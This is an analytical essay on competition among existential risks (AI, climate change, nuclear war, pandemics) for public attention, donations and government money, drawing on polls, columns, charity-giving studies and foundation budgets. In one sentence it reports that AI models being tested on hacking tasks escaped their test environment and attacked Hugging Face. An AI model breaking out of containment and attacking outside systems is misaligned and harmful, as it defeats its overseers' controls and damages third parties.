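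The comments also don't show that worry about one risk crowded out worry about another. A person can rank AI below nuclear war and still be quite worried about it and want the government to regulate it. And when a pollster asks people for a reason, they can easily point to the other threats named in the sentence. Some of the reasons also seem less convincing now than in 2023. For example, one person felt safe because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, couldn't reliably take dictation.

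### More urgent than climate change

A few weeks before signing the statement, Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped make modern AI possible, told Reuters that he wouldn't like to devalue climate change, which was "a huge risk too", but that AI "might end up being more urgent". He said the remedy for climate change was to stop burning carbon, whereas with AI it was "not at all clear what you should do". He wanted the world to put as much into making AI safe as into developing it. *The ‘godfather of A.I.’ says his technology is a bigger threat* (Daniel, 2023) reported the remark but changed its meaning in the headline by replacing "more urgent" with "bigger".

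Comparisons between AI and climate change became much more common in the second half of 2026. In July, models that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks escaped their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. In early September, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned from Anthropic over safety. By then, Wakefield (2026) had declared in *Frontier Panic* that AI had replaced climate change as the main perceived threat to the planet. In October, Chico Harlan's report in The Star, *The big threat has been climate change. Now comes AI* (2026), described both as frightening threats that people had created, and said AI had raced to the front of the global conversation. Both writers may be right about AI's rise, but AI can gain attention without climate change losing any, and GlobeScan's polling from earlier that year still had climate change among the public's top concerns.

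The bluntest case for AI was The Spectator Australia's *AI, not climate change, is the greatest threat to mankind* (2026). Its columnist complained that a Russian drone that had picked its own target in Ukraine, killing three civilians, got a few paragraphs while the press ran 156 articles about hosepipe bans (by an admittedly unscientific count). The columnist accepted that climate change would kill perhaps 250,000 extra people a year, but thought a one in twenty chance of losing everybody was worse. One can check this by multiplying it out over a century:

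$$0.05 \times 8\text{ billion} = 400\text{ million} \qquad\qquad 250{,}000 \times 100 = 25\text{ million}$$

On those numbers, AI is 16 times worse than climate change. But replacing the 5% with the superforecasters' 0.38% lowers the expected deaths from AI to about 30 million, roughly the same as from climate change. The 5% also comes from a survey question about the next 100 years, so it doesn't support the columnist's claim that the danger is "very soon". The columnist asks for "proportion", meaning at least as much space for AI as for a three-week heatwave, with no cut in climate coverage.

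Jack Hopkins, who writes a political newsletter, had called AI a bigger priority than climate change. In *We Know How to Stop Climate Change and Won't* (2026), Hopkins decided that this was too broad and replaced "bigger" with "sooner". Hopkins argues that climate change is the more certain catastrophe because scientists can measure it, while catastrophe from AI is a forecast made largely by people in the industry. But warming takes decades, and people at the AI companies talk about losing control within a year or two. Hopkins wants more public urgency about AI and says that attention, "not concern", is the scarce resource. This is close to the idea of a finite pool of attention, and it fits what Sisco and colleagues found during the pandemic.

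The weak step in the argument is inferring when people must act from when the harm will arrive. The deadline for acting is the date of the harm minus the time the remedy takes. Suppose an AI disaster would come in 2030 and take two years to prevent, while a climate disaster would come in 2070 and take 45 years to prevent. The deadline would then be 2028 for AI and 2025 for climate change. Hopkins knows that carbon dioxide already in the air commits the world to decades of warming, but this inertia is a reason to act early on climate change as well as to expect its damage late.

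Hopkins also thinks AI may be easier to fix, because it takes agreement among a few thousand people at about five companies, whereas climate policy needs the whole world to cooperate. Hinton was much less hopeful in 2023, when he called a pause "utterly unrealistic" because China wouldn't stop if the United States did.

### Prideaux's complaint

In *The Catastrophe We Prefer to Imagine* (2026), the environmental writer Margi Prideaux describes a community gathering a few weeks after deadly floods in Nepal. A few people there were waiting for news from friends in the region. Others stood around a phone, excited by a meme about a 10% chance that AI would wipe out humanity within a decade.

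Prideaux traces that number to a misreading of a survey of 272 AI experts. The experts gave at least a 10% probability to "catastrophic outcomes" from many kinds of AI risk, but the survey counted a million deaths or $100 billion in losses before 2030 as a catastrophe. The correction is useful, but the meme may have had another source. Hopkins reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, had put the risk of extinction this decade above 10%, though that is one researcher's estimate and not a survey finding.

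Prideaux's stronger complaint is that climate scientists spent decades meeting ever higher standards of proof, while people accepted a frightening forecast about AI almost at once. Extreme weather linked to climate change has also already cost hundreds of billions of dollars, enough to pass the survey's financial threshold. Prideaux reaches that total by adding up thousands of floods, fires and heatwaves, whereas the survey, as Prideaux describes it, asked about a single event of that size. But if the point is how much harm people suffer, it's hard to see why harm spread across many disasters should count for less than the same amount from one.

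The scene at the gathering is weaker evidence that AI *eclipsed* the floods. News of distant disasters fades quickly in most years, as Downs would have predicted, and people who hadn't heard about Nepal might have been talking about something else even without the meme. Prideaux wants readers to recognise a catastrophe that is already happening, and they can do so whether or not AI is the reason they overlook it.

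### Using climate change as a guide to AI

Other climate writers found the alarm about AI familiar. In *Is AI digital coal?*, the futurist Alex Steffen (2026) argues that the climate and AI crises are alike because both are unprecedented, both risks grew rapidly out of sight, and politicians denied both and stalled. Steffen teaches people to plan for a changing climate and hopes the same kind of planning will help them cope with AI.

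Heatmap News' *Climate Is Looming Over the AI Existential Risk Conversation* (2026) compares Anthropic to Exxon, whose scientists concluded around 1980 that burning fossil fuels could have catastrophic effects. One of those scientists estimated that humanity had five to ten years before it would face hard choices about energy.

Steffen points out that the parallel between AI and climate fails because some people in AI have a commercial interest in describing the worst case, which makes their product sound powerful. It is hard to imagine Exxon in 1972 promoting its oil by saying it would melt the ice caps. Climate campaigners learned to distrust companies that played down the danger, but that experience is less useful for judging AI companies that emphasize it, which campaigners now also have to do.

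Some climate writers asked their readers to add AI to their concerns. In September 2026, the journalist Andy Revkin told his readers that they needed to look closely at the warnings about AI, whether they cared most about the climate or politics.

### Opponents of climate policy join in

People who reject climate policy also compare climate change with AI risk, though not all in the same way. Gearino (2026) reports in *AI’s Meet-Cute With Climate Denial* that President Trump called concerns over both global warming and AI a "hoax", dismissing the two causes together.

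The climate-sceptic website Watts Up With That? has published contrasting arguments about AI risk. In October 2026 it ran a guest post that blamed much of the fear of AI on a charity movement and called it "crazy" to fund campaigns for global governance of AI. Less than six weeks later, the site's *Why Do Governments Hype the Risk of Climate Change* (2026) argued that national interests push governments beyond the scientific assessments, towards alarm on the climate and dismissal on AI. The contrast with AI helps the sceptic's case by making concern about the climate look like a political choice.

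An AI campaigner who says climate change matters less than AI risk may give an argument to people who want less done about climate change. Whether this has changed anyone's opinion is unknown.

### Data centres as common ground

AI companies need enormous data centers that use electricity, water and land, which gives climate campaigners a direct stake in AI. Truthdig's *AI Is Another Threat to the Climate* describes a report in which Greenpeace and five other environmental groups argued that AI would use more energy and water, help companies extract fossil fuels more efficiently, and spread false claims about the climate. Among other things, the groups wanted companies to disclose how much energy their AI uses.

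Some demands serve several causes. In December 2025 more than 230 environmental groups asked Congress for a moratorium on new data centres, mainly because of pollution, water use and electricity bills. Senator Bernie Sanders called for one the same month, to give democracy time to catch up with the technology. People who fear extinction from AI could also support a moratorium, because fewer computers would slow the training of more capable systems. McKibben (2026) combines these reasons in *A human environmentalism*. He calls the greenhouse effect by far the biggest threat to the world he loves, but also objects to AI for its data centres, its effect on jobs, the chance that it kills most people, and what it does to the meaning of human work. He wants to "pull the plug" on AI, as far as that is still possible.

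The alliance between climate campaigners and people who fear that AI could cause extinction holds while both want to stop data centre construction. If a company offers to run its data centre on new solar power and recycle its cooling water, it addresses much of the climate objection but not the fear of extinction. Strict safety tests for AI models would address much of that fear, but would not stop data centres from burning gas for power.

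The climate half of the case is also smaller than campaigners often suggest. Hopkins cites International Energy Agency projections that data centres' electricity use will roughly double between 2025 and 2030, to about 3% of the world's total, and that their share of carbon dioxide emissions will rise from about 0.5% to perhaps 1%. Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026), in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, give 3% as AI's share of global *energy* demand in 2030. If they mean all energy, not just electricity, that is about five times too high, since electricity is about a fifth of the energy people use. They also say that the world must cut emissions by 18% before the end of the decade to have even a slim chance of avoiding catastrophe. On the agency's figures, the growth of data centres would add about 0.5% to the world's emissions, or a thirty-sixth of that cut.

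Hattiangadi and colleagues, six academics, use the link to set the causes against each other. They argue that the race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most intellectual work, could hasten catastrophic climate change, and that this is the real existential risk. They consider the chance of AI destroying humanity minuscule, because nobody can give a precise plan for building AGI and there may be unforeseen obstacles. But these are reasons to be uncertain about the risk, which doesn't justify calling it minuscule.

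Some investors also link AI to climate change, but in defence of AI. In Heatmap News' *The Future Climate Benefits of AI Are Worth the Risks* (2026), Andrew Beebe concedes that Google's emissions rose by more than 50% in five years, but argues that AI's future benefits for the climate will be worth it.

### One clock for several threats

The oldest well-known appeal to combine several risks began with nuclear war alone. Scientists who had worked on the atomic bomb founded the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in 1945, and since 1947 it has used a clock to show how close it thinks humanity is to destroying itself. In 2007 the *Bulletin* added climate change to its reasons and moved the clock from seven minutes before midnight to five. It now also considers biological threats and AI, and in January 2026 it set the clock at 85 seconds to midnight, the closest ever.

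The *Bulletin* wants to alarm people enough that they press their leaders to act, and a single number is easy to report. Announcing it each January also gets every threat on the list some news coverage, much as a regular schedule guarantees some issues a hearing in Congress. Biological threats may benefit the most, since they get little coverage between outbreaks.

The Doomsday Clock combines several threats into one reading, so it can't show which of them caused a change. If two nuclear powers agreed to disarm in a year when AI became more dangerous, the clock might not move at all, and neither campaign could cite a change in it. The clock also suits slow threats better than fast ones. It didn't move during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, which was over before the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* could react.

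The Elders, a group of former presidents and other statespeople founded by Nelson Mandela in 2007, go further and propose a common cause. In February 2024, they and the Future of Life Institute published an open letter about climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI without proper governance. They blamed leaders who put short-term politics ahead of long-term problems and called for "long-view leadership". If they are right, leaders who thought further ahead would handle all four risks better, and progress on one needn't set back the others.

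The letter still made separate requests: money for clean energy, new talks on nuclear arms, a pandemic treaty and the first steps towards governing AI. Members of the World Health Organization have since adopted a pandemic agreement, in May 2025, but the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026. Each negotiation has its own obstacles, though leaders may share a short-term outlook.

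The letter had an extra advantage for the Future of Life Institute, which works mainly on AI, because it listed AI alongside three older threats and was signed by people known for their work on peace and disarmament. Campaigners can thus use a joint appeal to present a newer cause as equal to older ones without arguing that it is.

### Do combined appeals work better than single ones?

Nobody seems to have published an experiment comparing an appeal about one existential risk with an appeal about several. The closest is the European experiment on fuel taxes, in which mentioning a second crisis removed most of the support that a text about climate change had gained. That result is discouraging for joint appeals, but the texts presented the second crisis as a competitor, and the researchers asked only about a climate policy.

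Combining *policies* has worked better. In a 2020 survey experiment, Mildenberger and two colleagues found that Americans supported climate measures more when they were packaged with affordable housing or a higher minimum wage. But those additions promise voters something they want now, whereas adding nuclear war to an appeal about pandemics gives them another danger to fear.

A combined appeal can also be good for both causes and still be a bad choice for each campaign. Imagine that an AI campaign and a nuclear campaign each reach 1,000 different people. An appeal about one cause wins it 60 supporters. A combined appeal wins 40 for each cause, because it divides people's attention. The table shows how many supporters each cause gains:

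| | Nuclear campaign uses single appeals | Nuclear campaign uses combined appeals |
|---|---|---|
| **AI campaign uses single appeals** | AI 60, nuclear 60 | AI 100, nuclear 40 |
| **AI campaign uses combined appeals** | AI 40, nuclear 100 | AI 80, nuclear 80 |

Both causes do better if both campaigns combine than if neither does. Yet whatever the nuclear campaign chooses, the AI campaign wins 20 more supporters by talking only about AI, and the same is true for the nuclear campaign if it talks only about nuclear weapons. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. It may help explain why a body like The Elders, which doesn't depend on the success of one cause, is willing to make joint appeals while most specialist groups aren't.

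Campaigns lose the advantage of cooperating if a combined appeal has less than half of a single appeal's effect on each cause. If each of two campaigns made a combined appeal that won 25 supporters for each cause, each cause would gain 50, fewer than if the campaigns had worked separately. An experiment could test whether real appeals fall below that threshold. It would show different groups a message about AI, nuclear war, both or neither, and then ask everyone to sign a petition on each cause.

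## Do donors who give more to one risk give less to another?

When a donor gives £20 to a campaign on one existential risk, campaigns on other risks lose money only if the donor would otherwise have given it to them. The donor might instead have given it to an unrelated charity or spent it on themselves. Nobody seems to have tracked this for ordinary people who give to these campaigns, so the best evidence comes from natural disasters, which give people a sudden new reason to donate.

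### Deadly tornadoes

Deryugina and Marx (2020), in *Is the Supply of Charitable Donations Fixed?*, studied charitable giving around the 327 American tornadoes that killed at least one person between 2002 and 2017. They used tax records of the charitable deductions claimed each year in almost 27,000 ZIP codes, and compared years when a deadly tornado struck elsewhere in the state with years when none did. They focused on places more than 20 miles from the tornado's path, because people closer to it may have lost income, or given blankets and labour that don't appear in tax records.

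Each additional death raised donations from these places by about $2.2 million. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly $0.1 million to $4.3 million. The number of deaths is also a proxy for overall destruction, since each additional death was associated with about $18.5 million more in property damage.

The rise in total giving rules out a fixed charity budget, in which every extra dollar for one cause comes from another, but it doesn't rule out partial displacement. If tornado relief gained $3 million and other causes lost $0.8 million, total giving would still rise by $2.2 million, with a displacement rate of 0.8/3, or about 0.27.

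Deryugina and Marx therefore also looked at what charities received. Charities in the donors' areas did not lose money, and in an earlier draft they ruled out a substitution rate above 16%. They couldn't test for losses at organisations in other states, and most donors to a national campaign on nuclear weapons or AI would live in a different state from the organisation running it. The tax records also cover only the 30% or so of households that itemise their deductions. These households account for about 84% of the money individuals give, but poorer people may have tighter budgets for charity.

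### More giving, or the same giving earlier?

An appeal can raise a lot of money without increasing the total that people give. A donor might normally give £10 a month to aid charities and £10 a month to other charities, then give £30 to aid in January during a disaster appeal.

| What the appeal does | Aid charities: Jan, Feb, Mar | Other charities: Jan, Feb, Mar | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No appeal | £10, £10, £10 | £10, £10, £10 | £60 |
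| Raises total giving | £30, £10, £10 | £10, £10, £10 | £80 |
| Only changes the timing | £30, £0, £0 | £10, £10, £10 | £60 |
| Takes from other charities | £30, £10, £10 | £0, £5, £5 | £60 |

The aid charities' January income is the same in all three cases with an appeal. To tell the cases apart, researchers need records of what each donor gave to every charity over the following months.

Scharf, Smith and Ottoni-Wilhelm (2017), in *Lift and Shift*, used such records for 107,559 people who gave through accounts at Britain's Charities Aid Foundation between June 2009 and July 2014. The data covered 4.5 million donations to more than 80,000 charities. The economists studied six appeals by the Disasters Emergency Committee, which raises money for 13 large aid charities. They compared donations in the 20 weeks after each appeal with donations in the rest of the period.

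Donations to the committee and its members were 381% higher than normal in the first five weeks, and about 70% higher over the whole 20 weeks. They never fell below normal, so the appeals had not just led people to make their later aid donations early. Donations to other charities rose by 10% in the first five weeks, then fell below normal for long enough to cancel the gain, because people had made some of those donations early. Total giving was almost 7% higher over the 20 weeks.

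Over the whole period, donations to other charities were 0.8% lower than normal, which is statistically indistinguishable from no change. They would have had to fall by about 4.5% to offset the aid charities' whole gain. The best estimate is therefore that roughly 18% of that gain came from other charities, though the data are also consistent with zero. Health charities did worse than the rest, with donations down 5%, so one cause can lose much more than the average.

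Why other charities gained at first is unclear. The 2017 draft argues against the idea that a disaster appeal reminds everybody to give, because donations to other charities rose only among people who also gave to disaster relief. But in the American Economic Association's *Fundraising Appeals and the Lift/Shift Question* (2022), Sarah Smith, one of the three economists, favours a version of that idea in which people thinking about disaster relief are also reminded of other charities. If that is right, an appeal about AI could help a nuclear campaign that month, but the nuclear campaign would be unwise to count on the extra money lasting.

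### Reasons for doubt

British charities have sometimes concluded the opposite. After the Indian Ocean tsunami of December 2004, the Institute of Fundraising studied 100 leading charities, and The Independent reported that one in three had seen donations from individuals fall. Three-quarters of those blamed the tsunami appeal. However, a third of the charities had cancelled events or postponed appeals because they didn't expect to be able to compete, so some may have lost donations because they stopped asking for them.

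Political donations are a more serious exception. *Are Political and Charitable Giving Substitutes?* (Yildirim, Simonov and colleagues) found that in the six weeks after a foreign disaster, donations to the American Red Cross rose by 34.9% while political donations fell by 18.8%. These are percentages of different totals, so their ratio doesn't show how many dollars of political donations each extra dollar to the Red Cross displaced. Groups that work on existential risks spend much of their money trying to change policy, so their donors may behave more like political donors than like people who give to a cancer charity.

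Deryugina and Marx cite a review in which Gee and Meer call the evidence on whether people's budget for altruism is fixed "decidedly mixed". In many laboratory experiments, people give less to one charity when they can also give to another. Deryugina and Marx expect their own result to hold for other natural disasters and similar shocks, but leave open whether it holds for other causes.

Donors may respond differently to existential risks than to tornadoes. A tornado appeal lasts a few weeks and has victims whom donors can see on the news, while an appeal to prevent nuclear war has no end date and no victims to show yet. A person might find an extra £30 for an emergency but still treat a standing order as part of a fixed budget. Two existential risks may also be closer substitutes than disaster relief and a local theatre, particularly for somebody who has decided to give a certain amount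 each year to "protecting the future".

A few foundations and very rich people give far more money to work on existential risks than ordinary donors do. Once a foundation has set its budget for the year, each extra dollar for one programme has to come from another, though not necessarily from one that addresses another existential risk.

### MacArthur leaves nuclear security

The MacArthur Foundation's withdrawal from nuclear security is the clearest case of an existential risk losing a major funder. MacArthur had supported the field since the 1980s. The foundation's *Nuclear Challenges* puts its grants at $460 million over three decades, followed by $100 million between 2015 and 2020. The later grants were a "Big Bet", a time-limited programme with an ambitious goal. MacArthur wanted a stronger system of nuclear agreements by 2025 and, by 2030, an agreement on the uranium and plutonium that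 can be made into weapons.

An outside evaluator, ORS Impact, concluded in 2020 that the grants had done some good but offered no "line-of-sight" to either goal. According to the MacArthur Foundation's *A Year of Critical Work and Tough Calls*, it decided at the end of that year to leave the field for this reason. Three of its staff, Chang, Kalionzes and Schlater, give the same reason in *Hard Choices and Inspiring Creativity*. In February 2021, MacArthur told the groups it funded about the decision, and it gave the field a final $30 million over three years.

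Some recipients thought MacArthur had set the wrong test. Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association said in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur's Big Bets Are Winding Down* that people had been trying to end production of these materials since the 1960s, so nobody should have expected a breakthrough within five or ten years. This is a fair objection to the deadline, but it also means the goal was a poor one for a ten-year programme.

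There is little sign that MacArthur stopped funding nuclear security in order to fund another existential risk. It made the decision almost two years before ChatGPT made AI a popular subject. It didn't favour climate change either, because it scheduled all four of its Big Bets to end, on nuclear security, climate change, Nigeria and criminal justice. The climate programme had paid out $458.7 million, about three and a half times the nuclear total. John Palfrey, MacArthur's president, said that the foundation couldn't change with the times unless it ended programmes. Other work therefore gained the money that nuclear security lost, but we can't tell from the budget which work that was.

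MacArthur later took up AI, and in October 2025 it was part of a coalition that promised $500 million over five years (MacArthur Foundation, *Humanity AI Commits $500 Million to Build a People-Centered Future for AI*). The coalition focuses on work, education, democracy, the arts and security, and MacArthur's own new Big Bet is called "AI Opportunity". MacArthur's first grants in support of the coalition totaled $10 million (MacArthur Foundation, *$10 Million to Advance AI By and For People*). That is less than it used to give nuclear groups in an average year, and it came five years after MacArthur decided to leave the nuclear field. Anyone who added up its grants by topic would see nuclear funding fall and AI funding rise, and could easily mistake that for one existential risk displacing another.

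### Filling the gap

The exit prompted a new funder to enter the field. Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, started a nuclear programme in December 2021, partly because MacArthur was leaving, and planned to give up to $10 million at first. Toma (2022), in *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy*, calculated what this would mean for the field if Longview gave that much every year:

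$$\underbrace{\$47\text{m}}_{\text{field per year}} - \underbrace{\$15\text{m}}_{\text{MacArthur}} + \underbrace{\$10\text{m}}_{\text{Longview}} = \$42\text{m}$$

On this forecast, the field would lose $5 million a year and not $15 million, because a new donor would replace two-thirds of what MacArthur had given. Without Longview's money the sum comes to $32 million, close to the $30 million or so that Founders Pledge later reported. (Estimates of the field's size vary. One source counted $51.9 million in 2018 and another $81 million, and both put MacArthur's share at about half.)

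In December 2022, Longview edited its announcement, *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, to say that the amount was now "to be determined" while it looked for new funders. The edit doesn't explain what happened to the original money, but the timing is suggestive.

### The collapse of FTX

A month earlier, the cryptocurrency exchange FTX had gone bankrupt. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, had started a charitable fund, the FTX Future Fund, in February 2022 to work on threats to humanity's long-term future, including AI and engineered pandemics. The fund planned to give between $100 million and $1 billion that year and had committed about $160 million by September. Its staff resigned in November, and many recipients never got the money they had been promised. A group run by Bankman-Fried's brother that lobbied Congress on pandemic preparedness also lost its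 main source of funds.

FTX's collapse also hurt groups that had never taken its money. Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) paused most of its new commitments on AI and biosecurity while it worked out how selective it now had to be. Applicants who had lost an FTX grant were turning to the few large funders that remained.

Grants for AI safety and biosecurity rose and then fell together because the two fields shared a donor, FTX. The parallel trend is therefore not evidence against competition between them. In the months after FTX's bankruptcy, AI and pandemic projects were probably competing more than before, since each had to persuade the same reduced group of funders.

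### A new nuclear fund

Funders did not coordinate a response to MacArthur's exit from the nuclear field until 2025. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *New Philanthropic Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announced* (2025) reports pledges of up to $10.2 million from Carnegie, Founders Pledge, Longview, the foundation PAX sapiens and an anonymous donor. Carnegie, already the field's largest private funder, organised the consortium and promised up to $4 million over two years. If the others also spread their pledges over two years, the consortium will give about $5 million a year, a third of what MacArthur used to give.

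Not all of that is new money. Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026) lists 12 projects that received a total of $5.44 million. Carnegie's *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Awarded* (2026) gives its own contributions to eight of these projects, which add up to $2.99 million. Carnegie, which had funded nuclear work since 1983, therefore paid for 55% of the first round and might have spent much of that on nuclear work anyway. The consortium's other members contributed about $2.5 million. Sweden's Global Challenges Foundation has since joined the consortium.

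The first call drew nearly 500 applications. Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund* says the promising ones asked for over $68 million in total, so the consortium could fund about 8% of that amount. A second call followed in May 2026.

The harm MacArthur's departure did to the field is harder to establish. Toma predicted a "massive, potentially irreversible, brain drain". Rachel Bronson, who then ran the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, told Inside Philanthropy that the exit was proving disruptive, while John Tierney of the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation said his organisation was stable and would adjust. MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* found that many of the field's core organisations had made progress in finding new money, but conceded that the programme ended at a "sensitive moment". A foundation's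 review of its own exit is not fully independent evidence, and groups that closed or shrank are less likely to appear in any account.

The consortium also shows how AI's prominence might help nuclear work. Carnegie's president, Louise Richardson, hoped to attract funders who worry about new technologies, and the consortium planned to support research on how AI affects nuclear risk. Outside the consortium, Carnegie gave $400,000 for a programme to connect nuclear policy with AI. A donor who cares mainly about AI might pay for such work. But AI's prominence could also harm nuclear work if researchers drop older problems, such as guarding plutonium, to write proposals that mention AI.

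### AI's growing share

A funder whose total budget is growing can give more to one risk without giving less to another. In *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*, the head of both programmes at Coefficient Giving says it committed $168 million in 2024 to technical AI safety, security and training people for the field. In 2025 Coefficient Giving increased its total giving by over 50%, to more than $1 billion. If the increase was exactly 50%, to $1 billion, its 2024 total was about $670 million, a quarter of which went to the AI work, and its giving rose by about $330 million in 2025. Its AI grants could therefore have nearly tripled, to almost $500 million, without any cut to other causes.

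Some other causes did gain. Coefficient Giving is expanding its biosecurity grants alongside its AI grants, partly because it expects AI to make biological attacks easier. Outside existential risk, it raised the amount it sets aside for charities that GiveWell recommends, mostly in global health, to $175 million for 2026.

Money from donors other than Good Ventures, its main partner, more than doubled to over $200 million. These donors therefore supplied at least $100 million of the increase, or roughly 30%.

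Even so, funding for AI may have crowded out funding for other risks. If AI had stayed a minor subject, Good Ventures might have given the extra money to biosecurity, or started a large nuclear programme, which Coefficient Giving still doesn't have. It might also have given less in total. Nobody outside the foundation can tell which it would have done, and the people inside may not know either.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund leans much further towards AI. Most of its money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who co-founded Skype and was an early investor in the AI companies DeepMind and Anthropic. *SFF 2025 Funding by Cause Area* sorted the 89 organisations the fund recommended that year by subject, using their websites, and found that AI received 86% of the roughly $34 million total and biosecurity 7%, or about $2.4 million. A single year can't show whether AI's share has grown. Grants also depend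 on who applies, so a funder with no preference would still give most of its money to AI if far more AI groups than biosecurity groups applied.

### Careers as well as money

People who work on existential risks are scarce too. 80,000 Hours, a British non-profit that advises people on how to do good with their careers, is an important source of them. It had long ranked AI as the most pressing problem while also steering people towards biosecurity, nuclear security and other causes. In April 2025 it announced that it would concentrate on helping the world cope with artificial general intelligence, which it thought could plausibly arrive by 2030. It kept its older material on other problems online but planned to put most of its new work into AI.

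This is closer to a direct trade-off than anything in Coefficient Giving's accounts. An adviser's hour or a podcast episode spent on AI can't also go to pandemics, and the decision did not depend on new donors or more staff. It is uncertain how much other risks lose. A biologist who would once have heard about biosecurity from 80,000 Hours may instead hear about it from a colleague, or work on preventing people from using AI to design pathogens. A young diplomat who might have gone into arms control is perhaps easier to lose, because the nuclear field has so little money for recruiting.

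### The new AI fortunes

The AI boom has created donors who could change all these proportions. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, its non-profit parent, the OpenAI Foundation, received a stake of about 26%, then worth around $130 billion. The foundation announced an initial $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and to what it calls AI resilience, but set no deadline. In March 2026 it said it expected to spend at least $1 billion over the following year. Its plans for AI resilience included biosecurity.

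Those plans did not include nuclear war. It would take very little money to change the nuclear field. Just 3% of $1 billion is $30 million, about as much as all philanthropists together were giving to the field after MacArthur left. Doubling philanthropy for climate mitigation would take at least nine times the foundation's whole budget for that year.

Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, and the company has matched some employees' gifts of shares to charity. This money can fund research only after the pledges become grants and the shares are sold. Many of these donors have thought about the dangers of AI for years, so AI safety will probably get a large part of what they give. Most of the money wouldn't exist without the AI boom, so giving it to AI safety takes little away from nuclear security.

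New donors to AI can still affect other risks through the older funders. Coefficient Giving says that many of its best AI grantees want less than half of their money to come from any single source, so each dollar from another donor can allow Good Ventures to give about one more. Suppose a newly rich engineer gives $1 million to such a group and Good Ventures adds $1 million. If Good Ventures has a fixed budget and takes its $1 million from biosecurity, AI safety gains $2 million and biosecurity loses $1 million, a displacement rate of 1/2. But if the engineer pays for something that Good Ventures would otherwise have funded, Good Ventures can give that $1 million to biosecurity.

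Fortunes made in AI could also collapse, as FTX's did. If AI companies' share prices fell sharply, money for AI safety would shrink, and so would any grants for work on pandemics or nuclear war that had come to depend on the same donors. Founders Pledge, which runs a single fund for all three risks, tries to bring more donors into biosecurity so that critical work doesn't depend on one funder.

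## Do governments trade one catastrophic risk off against another?

A government can move more money between risks in one budget than most donors give in a decade. But budgets change for many reasons, so it is hard to tell whether spending on one risk has reduced spending on another. The cleanest evidence comes from American aid for disasters abroad, because other big news stories take airtime from these disasters at times unrelated to how much help the victims need.

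### Disasters during the Olympics

In May 1999 a storm in India killed 278 people. On the same day a teenager shot six classmates at a school near Atlanta, and American network news covered the shooting but not the storm. About a year earlier, when there was less other news, the networks had covered a storm that killed 250 people in India. The US ambassador soon declared the earlier storm a disaster and its victims received American aid, but the victims of the 1999 storm received none.

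*News Droughts, News Floods, and U.S. Disaster Relief* (Eisensee and Strömberg, 2007) covers 5,212 natural disasters in 143 countries between 1968 and 2002. American television networks reported on around 10% of them, and the Office of Foreign Disaster Assistance, usually the first American agency to respond, sent relief to 19%.

Simply comparing disasters that made the news with those that didn't would overstate the effect of coverage, because the worst disasters tend to get both coverage and aid. Officials who have already decided to help may also alert reporters. Eisensee and Strömberg needed something that changes the coverage without changing the need for aid, and they used other news:

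1. They measured how crowded the news was after each disaster. One measure was whether the Olympics were on. The other, "news pressure", was the number of minutes a typical evening broadcast gave to its top three items, averaged over the next 40 days.
2. They checked that neither measure was related to how many people the disaster killed or affected, after allowing for the country, the type of disaster, the month and the year.
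3. They estimated how much crowded news reduced the chance of coverage, and how much it reduced the chance of relief.
4. They divided the fall in relief by the fall in coverage.

Each extra minute of news pressure lowered the chance of coverage by 1.63 percentage points and the chance of relief by 1.19 points. If crowded news affects relief only through coverage, then

$$\text{effect of coverage on relief} = \frac{1.19}{1.63} \approx 0.73$$

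so coverage raises the chance of relief by about 73 points. With more controls and both measures together, the estimate is 68 points, with a standard error of 25. The Olympics alone give 110 points, which is impossible for a probability and shows how rough these numbers are.

The estimate applies only to disasters that editors would cover on a quiet news day but drop on a busy one. The 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would have received aid without any coverage, and many small floods would have received no aid even with coverage. Eisensee and Strömberg think coverage raises the chance of relief by at most 16 percentage points when averaged over all disasters.

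A disaster during the Olympics was about 5 percentage points less likely to receive relief than one on an ordinary day, and needed three times as many deaths to have the same chance. A disaster that struck when the news was most crowded needed about six times as many deaths as one that struck when it was quietest.

The events that distract editors might also distract officials, in which case the news coverage itself would matter less. To test this, Eisensee and Strömberg excluded the four Summer Olympics that had caused political trouble, and relief fell just as much during the others. They also excluded the third of each year's disasters that happened when the news was most crowded. The estimated effect of coverage hardly changed, though with fewer disasters some of the steps behind the estimate were no longer statistically significant. An ambassador in Dhaka has little reason to neglect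 a flood because of the Olympics, so news coverage seems the most natural explanation.

Disasters don't always compete for coverage. The networks were about 7 percentage points more likely to cover a disaster if they had covered one of the same type on another continent in the previous three days.

### Why relief is a poor guide to prevention

The Olympics drew news coverage away from disasters but didn't receive the aid that disaster victims lost. The study therefore shows that losing attention can cost a cause public money, but not that a competing cause gets it. It also measures whether victims received relief, not how much. In the years it covers, a disaster declaration let the ambassador spend up to $25,000 immediately, and other agencies often added far more. One official could make that first decision within days, whereas Congress has to approve a budget for pandemic preparedness.

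Politicians also have less to gain from disaster prevention than from relief. Marginal Revolution's *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2021) quotes the abstract of a study by the political scientists Healy and Malhotra, who found that American voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevents about $15 of later damage.

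A president may lose votes for ignoring a televised earthquake but probably won't for ignoring the risk from asteroids, even in a slow news week. Crowded news might therefore harm prevention less than relief, because attention brings in so little money for prevention anyway. Researchers would struggle to test this in the same way, because a disaster that hasn't happened has no date to compare with the dates of the Olympics.

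### The microbiologists' complaint

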